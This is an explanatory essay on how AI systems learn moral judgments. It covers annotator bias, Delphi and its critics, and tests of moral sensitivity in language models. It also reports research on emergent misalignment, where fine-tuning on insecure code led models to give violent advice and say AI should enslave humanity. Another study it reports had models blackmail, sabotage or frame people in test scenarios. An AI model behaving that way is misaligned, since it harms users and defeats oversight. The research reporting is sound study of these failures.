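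The calculation weakens the argument for innate knowledge by showing how a child can learn an unstated distinction from a few examples. But the child in the calculation already has both rules in mind, and Mikhail's supporters can ask where those rules came from. The examples may also not be a random sample, since parents probably notice a push more often than a failure to help.

Children also judge the rules that adults give them. Railton cites research in which three- and four-year-olds from a range of cultures questioned an authority's rule when they thought it harmful or unfair, and gave the harm or unfairness as their reason. Children of that age will also share what they gained from a joint activity to make up for an unfair distribution. They evidently have some standard besides obedience. Railton thinks they learned it from experience. Four-year-olds have had time to do so, but an innate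 moral sense would produce the same behaviour. His account also requires infants to be born curious and willing by default to trust and cooperate. Infants who relied on no one without proof of trustworthiness would miss the experiences that could provide that proof.

Adults can learn a rule from corrections even when the rule is morally irrelevant. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), 130 people imagined choosing which of two groups of kidnapped strangers to save. A picture showed each group as the face of a die, with small figures of people inside the dots. The groups were always equal in size, but one had fewer dots with more people in each. Some participants read "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer dots, and others whenever they saved the group with more. After each choice, they also had to select the correct option. The people learning to choose fewer dots followed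 that rule in 94% of the 30 training choices and in 97% of 20 further choices without feedback.

A second experiment, with 240 new participants, used the same training but then made the groups unequal in size. When the larger group had fewer dots, people who had received no feedback saved it 89% of the time, while people who had learned from 30 corrections to choose more dots saved it 66% of the time. The paper emphasises that participants mostly abandoned the learned rule when following it would have meant more deaths, but the training still made them less likely to save the larger group. Some may have treated the task as a puzzle about dots, but the others had a reason to resist the feedback because they already believed that more lives matter more. A network that started from random weights would have no such belief to counteract the corrections.

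### When the teachers are wrong

The feedback about dots recorded what the experimenters had decided to call correct. A moral label likewise records somebody's opinion, and whether that opinion is correct is a further question. Developers often collect several opinions about each case and keep the majority's. Suppose a case has a correct verdict, and five annotators judge it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. The probability that at least three of them are right is

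10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

where the three terms are for exactly three, four and five correct annotators. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, and with 25 such annotators the figure would be about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result behind this calculation in 1785.

Now suppose the case is about a husband who opened his wife's letter, and all five annotators come from a community that lets husbands do so. If this bias reduces each annotator's chance of being right from 70% to 30%, the same formula shows that the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 25 such annotators, it is right about 2% of the time, so hiring more people from the same community makes the labels worse.

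Agreement among the annotators does not reveal the problem. All five agree about 17% of the time whether each has a 70% or a 30% chance of being right, because the probability is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ in both cases. The same people usually label the test cases too, so a network would score higher by learning the community's exception for husbands than by reaching the correct verdict.

Some philosophers deny that moral verdicts can be correct independently of what people think. They could still count a label as mistaken if the annotators would reject it when better informed or more impartial, which is how Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to correct a surgeon's decisions. Asking annotators for reasons would help identify such mistakes, because other people could then examine the reason behind the label "permissible", such as "he is her husband", and reject it.

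### Narrow lessons with wide effects

A model can also learn more from examples than their creators intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on 6,000 programming tasks answered with code that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice about the version of the study in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers gave violent advice, and others recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

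*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped to show what had caused the broad misalignment. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users had openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Giving someone flawed code without warning is a betrayal, but these users had asked for it, so providing it was a service. Tom's phone call changes what Maya does in much the same way, though she opens the same letter.

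Later tests found that the second control could also produce misaligned models. Dubiński and colleagues put the original questions into a classroom setting that resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on the openly requested code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o models almost never did. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

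In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Rewarding wrong answers also caused misalignment, which is surprising because a reward carries much less information than an example answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of this kind of conduct and that training only made the representation more active. They found a feature in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

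Such a feature could come from fiction and other writing about bad people. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to similar features in four other models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this explanation, training on insecure code selected a character the model had already learned from text, rather than teaching it what malice is. That would explain how 6,000 programming tasks could affect answers about so many other subjects.

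In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that training switches a model to an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each test question was from the average representation of the training questions. The greater the distance, the less malicious the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers did not become less malicious with distance. They also changed the format while keeping the content the same, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code and code as advice. These changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

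These results count against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a character that appears mainly in contexts like the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results. Even this interpretation may be too simple. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in the kinds of misconduct they showed, so a single malicious trait can't account for all the results.

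It is also unclear how easily good examples undo the damage. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first needed only 40 examples of safe advice to correct a model trained on risky financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Its misalignment on ordinary questions almost vanished, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to format them like code.

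### From lists of rules to explained values

If a model can extend a lesson so far beyond its examples, developers have reason to state which lesson they mean. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a written constitution. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic reasons that a model needs to apply broad principles, and not just mechanically follow specific rules, to judge well in unforeseen situations.

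Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent and predictable than cultivated judgment and make violations easier to identify. It therefore keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. Defenders of top-down machines claim much the same advantages for stated principles.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In March 2026 OpenAI described it as a combination of background values and explicit rules. The company uses it to train and evaluate its models, and changes parts of it in response to public feedback and real-world use.

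Both documents state some of what matters morally, so a model trained on either has a partly explicit account of moral features. It still has to rely on what it learned from other text to recognise harm in a particular case.

Values can also conflict. Researchers at Anthropic report that when a specification contains conflicting principles and no guidance on choosing between them, the training signal becomes mixed and models resolve the conflict in different ways. One rater might reward the chatbot for protecting Tom's privacy and another for helping to find him. Both raters could use an explanation of why privacy matters in their reasoning, but they could still weigh it differently.

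### Testing reasons against right conduct

The new approach assumes that models generalise better from reasons than from correct behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They placed the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

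The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that always behaved properly when faced with temptations much like those in the tests. The model's rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant behaved equally well but also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

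A smaller dataset of 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), about a 28th the size of the larger one, worked as well and looked much less like the tests. The user faced the dilemma, as Maya does, and the assistant gave advice. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of 1%. Unlike training on imitations of the tests, training on advice also improved the trained model's results in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

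Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large collection of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the company's test, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to it in up to 96% of trials. A perfect score is weak evidence on its own, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly as well after training on scenarios like those in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

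The results support teaching reasons, but the reasons were not the only thing that changed. The researchers gave the model that wrote the answers with ethical reasoning extra instructions, which may have made its answers more careful in other ways. The longer answers in Rao and colleagues' experiment show how such a difference can mislead. A stricter test would combine the same good conduct with explanations that are equally long but morally irrelevant. If those worked equally well, the quality of the reasons would not explain the results. The researchers also compared reasons with demonstrations of good conduct, but did not compare either with bare verdicts on the same cases.

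Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, which suggests that the models had not merely memorised it. But after this training, a model still answered the same question differently depending on whether it was asked for its own view or Claude's, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

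## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, most of which came without explanations. Its public demonstration drew over four million queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). The main account of the project is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence.

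Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. A team that included three of Delphi's developers had already trained T5-11B on questions that require common sense, producing a model called UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on moral judgments. They chose UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. For example, judging a suggestion that a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous.

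The moral judgments came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets. Social Chemistry provides about 1.5 million items, many of them from rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Moral Stories provides 144,000 items about characters who act well or badly, and Social Bias Frames provides 28,000 about offensive and inoffensive social media posts. Another 21,000 come from ETHICS, a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues of whether language models can predict moral judgments. ETHICS covers justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday morality, but the Norm Bank uses only its short everyday scenarios, which have clear-cut answers. As Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, much of the underlying material came from Reddit, especially the forum "Am I the Asshole".

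A program generated some of the 1.7 million items, so not all of them are separate human verdicts. It reversed rules of thumb to create false ones, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and labelled these as statements to reject. It also turned statements into questions and combined the same action with different amounts of background.

The rules of thumb amount to a very long, disorderly list of what matters morally, although Delphi's developers did not write such a list themselves. Many of the rules are contributory standards. For example, protecting someone's feelings can count in favour of an act without making it right overall. Labels such as "rude" and "irresponsible" also suggest what is wrong with an act. Delphi therefore had more explicit guidance than a system that learns only from cases labelled "wrong" or "permissible".

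Delphi can agree or disagree with a statement. For example, it answers "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". It also classifies situations as good, discretionary or bad and outputs a short phrase for each, such as "it is irresponsible" for driving a friend to the airport without bringing a licence.

### Rawls's decision procedure

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". An investigator would present many moral cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments. Rawls never carried this out, and it would hardly have been practical on a large scale at the time.

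The resemblance is only partial. Rawls wanted considered judgments from competent judges and hoped to find principles that people could state. Delphi's developers used the verdicts of paid crowdworkers, and training produced 11 billion weights.

Rawls later argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people should revise their principles when these conflict with firm judgments about cases, but should also give up widely held judgments that conflict with justice. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi completes only the part of this method that starts from judgments.

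They give two reasons for starting there rather than with principles. The first is that machines have difficulty applying abstract rules, especially when the rules conflict. For example, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. This reason is weaker now, since Anthropic's experiments with Claude suggest that a language model can learn a good deal from stated principles and the reasons behind them.

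The second reason is that learning from many people's views reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. This holds for individual verdicts, which the researchers did not write, but they still chose the datasets and decided to treat moral and social norms alike. They admit that such choices were unavoidable.

### Agreement with held-out judgments

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on Norm Bank items excluded from its training. For the main result, three crowdworkers rated whether each of 1,000 answers was a plausible moral judgment, and the majority rating counted. Delphi's accuracy was 92.8%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points for a sample of this size.

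| Model | Accuracy on held-out Norm Bank items |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in its instructions | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

These comparisons are out of date. GPT-4 had already closed more than half of the gap between GPT-3 and Delphi. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-3 and GPT-4 both failed to handle small changes of context, but current chatbots handle them routinely. The results therefore no longer support the paper's conclusion that general models need a moral textbook. Delphi's advantage on the Norm Bank itself comes partly from familiarity with the test, because Delphi was trained on items with the same format and conventions. Seeing some examples was enough to raise GPT-3's score by 22.6 points.

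Delphi reached most of its accuracy with very little of the Norm Bank. Trained on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, it was 86.9% accurate. Training on the full set, a thousand times as much data, raised this to 93.2%. Most of what Delphi needed for these items was probably already in UNICORN, which had learned from ordinary text and common-sense questions. The moral training may have mainly taught Delphi which of the things it already represented should determine the answer.

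The type of example also mattered. Jiang and colleagues compared training on simple actions, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included combinations, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture led to 89.7% accuracy and the simple actions to 87.1%, although the mixed set was only a seventh the size. We would expect this if features interact, because separate examples of speaking and of libraries don't show how to judge speaking in a library.

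### Bears and lawnmowers

Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The last two cases both contain the words "killing", "bear" and "child", so none of those words alone can explain the difference. Delphi also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong, so it had not learned to excuse every action described as "to save a child".

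Some of Delphi's judgments are harder to explain by single words. Delphi classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as acceptable for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere, a description that doesn't mention noise or neighbours. A natural explanation is that Delphi had learned to connect remoteness with not disturbing anyone, although a few hand-picked examples cannot establish this.

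For a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added context to simple actions, and Delphi was 16.1% more accurate on them than GPT-3. Whenever the added context shifted people's verdicts, Delphi's output shifted in the same direction. It matched both the direction and the size of the change in 74.5% of cases, so it was better at detecting whether a detail made an action better or worse than at estimating how much the detail mattered.

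Mistakes in the public demonstration fit this pattern. Users found that Delphi could misjudge queries such as "mass genocide for greater good". A system could make this mistake if it had learned that good purposes often excuse bad acts, but not which acts are too bad for any good purpose to excuse. The Norm Bank contains few such cases because its descriptions of everyday quarrels rarely mention genocide.

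The 92.8% score could not have revealed this weakness, because the held-out items come from the same datasets as the training items and share their gaps and shortcuts. Talat and colleagues add that nobody knows what a representative sample of all moral situations would look like. The items also contain little irrelevant detail, like other short test stories, so they hardly test moral sensitivity.

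### Social bias and a narrow sample

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got about 105 of them wrong, or 1.3%. The error rate was about 6% for groups defined by economic position, such as homeless people, but zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation.

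When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The first wording is also ambiguous, because someone who denies that poor people have a right may be reporting that a society fails to respect it, not expressing a prejudice. The errors that remained with "should", including some about homeless people and people from North Korea, are better evidence of bias.

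The judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi had learned some facts about other cultures, since it labeled greeting people with a kiss on the cheek normal in France but rude in Vietnam. However, it labeled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean and offensive.

Delphi does not represent Americans evenly either. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared its answers on US social issues with those of people who had used ISideWith, a website that matches voters with parties. If a share *p* of people answer yes and the rest answer no, the measure of disagreement is

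*C* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 when 90% agree. A model that reflected public opinion should be less certain about more divisive issues, but Delphi's uncertainty had no relation to *C*. Most of its answers were confident whether or not people disagreed.

Rystrøm also measured how close Delphi's answers were to each party's, treating the model's output as a prediction of the percentage who would say yes. Its answers were 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' than to those of users overall, and 14 points further from Republicans'. The exact figures mean little, because ISideWith's users are not a representative sample and Delphi was not trained to predict percentages. But the direction fits the makeup of US crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and more liberal than the population.

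### Looking for principles

Delphi's verdicts might follow consistent principles that nobody had supplied. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for such principles with questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They rewrote each question as several statements or situations because small changes in wording can change Delphi's answer.

On a questionnaire about three kinds of moral concern, Delphi's answers gave the most importance to autonomy, followed by divinity (which includes purity and religious duty) and community. On another, its answers ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On a third, which measured two parts of utilitarianism, its answers fully supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important but never supported harming someone for the greater good.

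Fraser and colleagues then used these results to predict Delphi's verdicts on particular cases, with mixed success. Delphi rejected pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and it rejected eight other sacrifices of one person for the benefit of others. But it accepted diverting the trolley so that it would kill one worker instead of five, which conflicts with its answers about harm. Many people make the same distinction, so Delphi's verdicts may have been closer to people's verdicts than to any principle in the questionnaire.

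Other predictions failed too. People who emphasise autonomy usually tolerate disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi classified all five such stories as wrong. It also classified 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. The developers deliberately included social norms, which partly explains this result. But a system that cannot distinguish bad manners from wrongdoing has not learned which features matter morally.

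Some of Delphi's answers contradicted each other. It disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, but also with the statement that such an action may be wrong. Of two religious justifications for an action, being in accordance with scripture scored 10 out of 10, while being a religious tradition scored 3.5.

Fraser and colleagues reason that Delphi must have learned some general principles, because it can judge new situations. This doesn't follow if a learner can go directly from old cases to new ones, as Harman suggested. The questionnaires don't settle the matter either, because a model's stated agreement with a principle doesn't guarantee that its verdicts follow it. The results do show that Delphi's answers resemble the values of young, educated, liberal Westerners, who probably provided most of the labels. Fraser and colleagues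 suspect that keeping only the majority label for each case removed other views. A majority vote also preserves a bias that most annotators share, as with the husband's letter.

### Adding constraints from above

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding the other half of Rawls's method. For the first, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. They had at least three annotators correct the answers to each query, then added these judgments to the training data. The error rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the statements were worded with "should".

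Crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts in Delphi+, but the researchers decided that these subjects needed more attention. That decision required a view about which errors were unjust.

The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, uses stated principles directly. It breaks a situation into parts, rewords it in several ways, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. Another program infers likely causes and consequences, which the system compares with ten moral rules adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The system then looks for the highest-scoring set of verdicts to keep. Each verdict it keeps adds three points if it is about the whole situation, or one if it is about a part or comes from a rule. Each conflicting pair adds one point if the system does not keep both.

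Suppose Delphi gives "mass genocide for greater good" a positive verdict but gives "mass genocide" alone a negative one, and the rules produce three more negative verdicts. The positive verdict conflicts with each of the four negative ones. Keeping only the positive verdict earns 7 points, three for the verdict and four for avoiding the conflicts. Keeping all five verdicts also earns 7, all for the verdicts, because it avoids none of the conflicts. Keeping only the four negative verdicts earns 8, four for the verdicts and four for avoiding the conflicts, so the system discards Delphi's original answer and outputs a negative verdict.

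Adding rules made Delphi-Hybrid 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demonstration, where training data were scarce, but 2.0% less accurate on Norm Bank items, where data were plentiful. People can also see which verdicts the system kept and correct a rule they disagree with. But the rules rely on lists of morally important terms that the researchers drew up, so this improvement came from restoring part of the explicit account of moral features that Delphi had left out.

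### Description or moral authority

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project and consider such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They accept that a dataset of judgments might help describe what a population thinks. But they argue that an output such as "it's wrong" is an instruction about how to act, not a description of anyone's opinion, so the model turns a sample of opinions into a moral standard.

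They compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, which anyone could confirm by weighing the animal. Moral opinions have no such check, and the average opinion may only reflect the prejudices of the time. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn that discrimination is acceptable.

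Societies have often corrected such views through argument. Talat and colleagues think that automated verdicts would hinder this, because users can't argue with the crowdworkers and no one in particular is responsible for the answer. Delphi's history gives this concern some support. An early version labeled aborting a baby as murder, and a later one labeled it as acceptable. Fraser and colleagues note that a large minority of Americans would reject the new answer, yet neither answer indicated that people disagree.

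Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. They designed it to predict the judgments of particular participants, and they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents. They also say Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions, and the demonstration carried a warning against using it for advice. They answer critics who think moral disagreement makes such projects hopeless by pointing to research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found important similarities between people's moral systems.

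The reply that Delphi only describes its annotators' opinions is sound as far as prediction goes, since a model can predict opinions without anyone treating them as correct. But it fits badly with other parts of the project. If Delphi only described its annotators, reproducing their biases would be a success. Jiang and colleagues count it as a failure, and they judge Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than the annotators' beliefs.

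They also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive of several continuations of a story, and some of them took part in a separate study that used it to keep agents in a text-based game from taking harmful actions. In both uses, the predicted opinions serve as a standard of conduct. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that critics objected to presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgment, which blurred the line between describing and prescribing.

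Delphi's descriptive purpose would be clearer if it reported, for example, that 70% of its annotators would probably call an act wrong and 30% would not. Users would then see the disagreement and know whose opinions they were reading. However, Fraser and colleagues point out that even an accurate percentage would not settle what a machine should do.

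## Whether language models notice what matters in an unfamiliar case

Delphi's test items were so short that nearly every word mattered. Anyone judging a real situation must first pick out the relevant details from many irrelevant ones. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether general-purpose language models can do this.

Most test stories help the model notice what matters. According to *Discerning What Matters*, writers usually choose telling verbs, keep only details of obvious moral importance, and frame the story as a dilemma that ends in a question. They also leave out eye-catching but irrelevant details, such as the weather or brand names, and readers assume that whatever remains is there for a reason.

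The story "Tom has been missing for two days. Should Maya open his private letter to find out where he is?" tells the model that Tom may be in danger and that the letter is private, which are the two features that conflict. In a less explicit version, Maya comes to water Tom's plants, steps over two days' newspapers on the doormat, and finds the letter between a gas bill and a takeaway menu. The model then has to notice the newspapers, because they are the only sign that Tom may be in danger.

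In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Almost all used stories that marked the relevant features in advance, and only one gave models a raw stream of information. A third of the papers tested moral sensitivity in some form, and 4% tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

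### Neutral descriptions

Daniel Kilov and colleagues ran the two experiments in *Discerning What Matters* to find out how much this marking helps. They asked six language models to advise the main character of a story. Each model had to name up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and say what else it would be useful to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

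The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. In one, a technology reviewer must decide whether to criticise a potentially harmful product. The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. GPT-4o had helped to rewrite these stories without morally loaded language. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers. About 590 people judged the answers in each experiment.

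In one of the new stories, Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The day is warm, a train passes and dogs bark. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan is slim and tall. He reports that the home is unsuitable and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what else, if anything, he should do. The story doesn't mention neglect, so a reader has to work out that the children's thinness may matter and that Ethan's slimness does not.

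Kilov and colleagues converted people's choices into scores using the same kind of formula developers use to compare chatbot answers. A model that scores 0.33 above the human answers should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.33), or about 58%, of its comparisons with them. The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features as these win percentages, and "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

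| Model | Wins against human answers, published stories | Wins against human answers, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any dimension in the first experiment, but three did worse at identifying features in the second. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. The models and people were about equal at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion on the new stories, and Gemini was better than people at identifying missing information. The models' main weakness was therefore in the first step, identifying features, as one would expect if the features had already been identified for them in the published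 stories.

However, the new stories differed from the old ones in being unpublished, using neutral language and containing more clutter. The models may have done better on the published stories partly because they had trained on them. The human answers also came from different people, and because the models are scored relative to those answers, a better set of human answers would make every model look worse.

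For each story, the researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several people's answers, so the human standard was higher than a typical person's answer. Three of the six models still matched it, although GPT-4o may have had an advantage on stories it had helped to rewrite. The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension. Training in philosophy may not help people notice what matters, or the judges, who were not philosophers, may have been unable to recognise the better answers.

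### The same features with more noise

Kilov and several of the same colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in their 2026 paper, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They tested whether a model names the same features after irrelevant material is added to a story, a method that uses no human answers. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 stories about personal, professional and institutional life and about people outside one's own group. GPT-5.4 wrote the stories to cover 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

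The researchers added noise by putting a short, unrelated anecdote before the story, adding irrelevant details to the story itself, or putting an unrelated conversation before it, as might happen in an ordinary chat. The anecdote could be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed all the morally relevant features they could find.

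To compare two lists, a separate program represents each feature as a long row of numbers, arranged so that phrases with similar meanings have similar rows. The similarity of two rows *a* and *b* is

cos *θ* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program finds the closest match in the second list for each feature in the first, then averages these similarities.

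The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Each of these models scored well above its own baseline, the score for lists from two unrelated stories, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A very small model, with half a billion weights, scored close to or below the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

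But an average score can stay high when a model misses one important feature. Suppose a model lists four features of the story about Tom's letter, but omits the danger he may be in when noise is added. If the other three match at 0.9 and the closest match for danger is only 0.55, the score is (3 × 0.9 + 0.55) / 4 ≈ 0.81. This is within the range the models achieved, although the feature that should settle the verdict is missing.

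The wording of the stories also still signaled their moral features. The researchers used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to reject stories with too few moral words, and preferred those whose wording most clearly expressed the intended concern. MORPH-1K therefore tests whether irrelevant details distract a model from features that the wording makes plain. The second 2025 experiment removed that wording. The two results are compatible, because a model could ignore the barking dogs in Ethan's story and still overlook the children.

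### Stable lists and unstable verdicts

MORPH-1K took its unrelated anecdotes from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which had found that such anecdotes could change models' verdicts considerably. Unpleasant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, made a small Llama model less likely to choose the clearly better of two actions, by an average of 30 percentage points. On items from Delphi's Norm Bank, they raised a small Gemma model's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

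Three of the four main models that Shaw and colleagues tested had only 3 or 4 billion weights, and the effects were smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1. This explains some of the disagreement with MORPH-1K, but the two studies also measured different things. When Shaw and colleagues used longer stories from the forum "Am I the Asshole", the anecdotes shifted the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 points, but the moral values that models mentioned in their reasons did not vary significantly. So a model can cite much the same considerations and still reach a different verdict.

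Larger models can also have unstable verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gave nine models simulated jobs, each with one decision to make. In one job, the model is a technical-support agent instructed to recommend upgrades where they suit the customer. It is helping a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because of budget concerns. The researchers wrote five versions of each case with the same facts and figures but different wording. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording could shift how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

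GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus took part in both this study and MORPH-1K. Their lists of features were stable, but rewording could change how often they chose an action by 97, 86 and 55 percentage points respectively. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. The stories and the kinds of noise also differed, so only a test that asked the same model for both features and a decision could show how often its decision changes while its list of features stays the same.

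These were only three dilemmas, all deliberately difficult, and either action was defensible in each. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that surface edits had little effect on verdicts about everyday dilemmas. Changing the point of view, or whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, had a larger effect. Unstable verdicts were concentrated in borderline cases. A model may give the same verdict on most versions of the letter case and waver only where people would disagree anyway.

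### Changes that should affect the verdict

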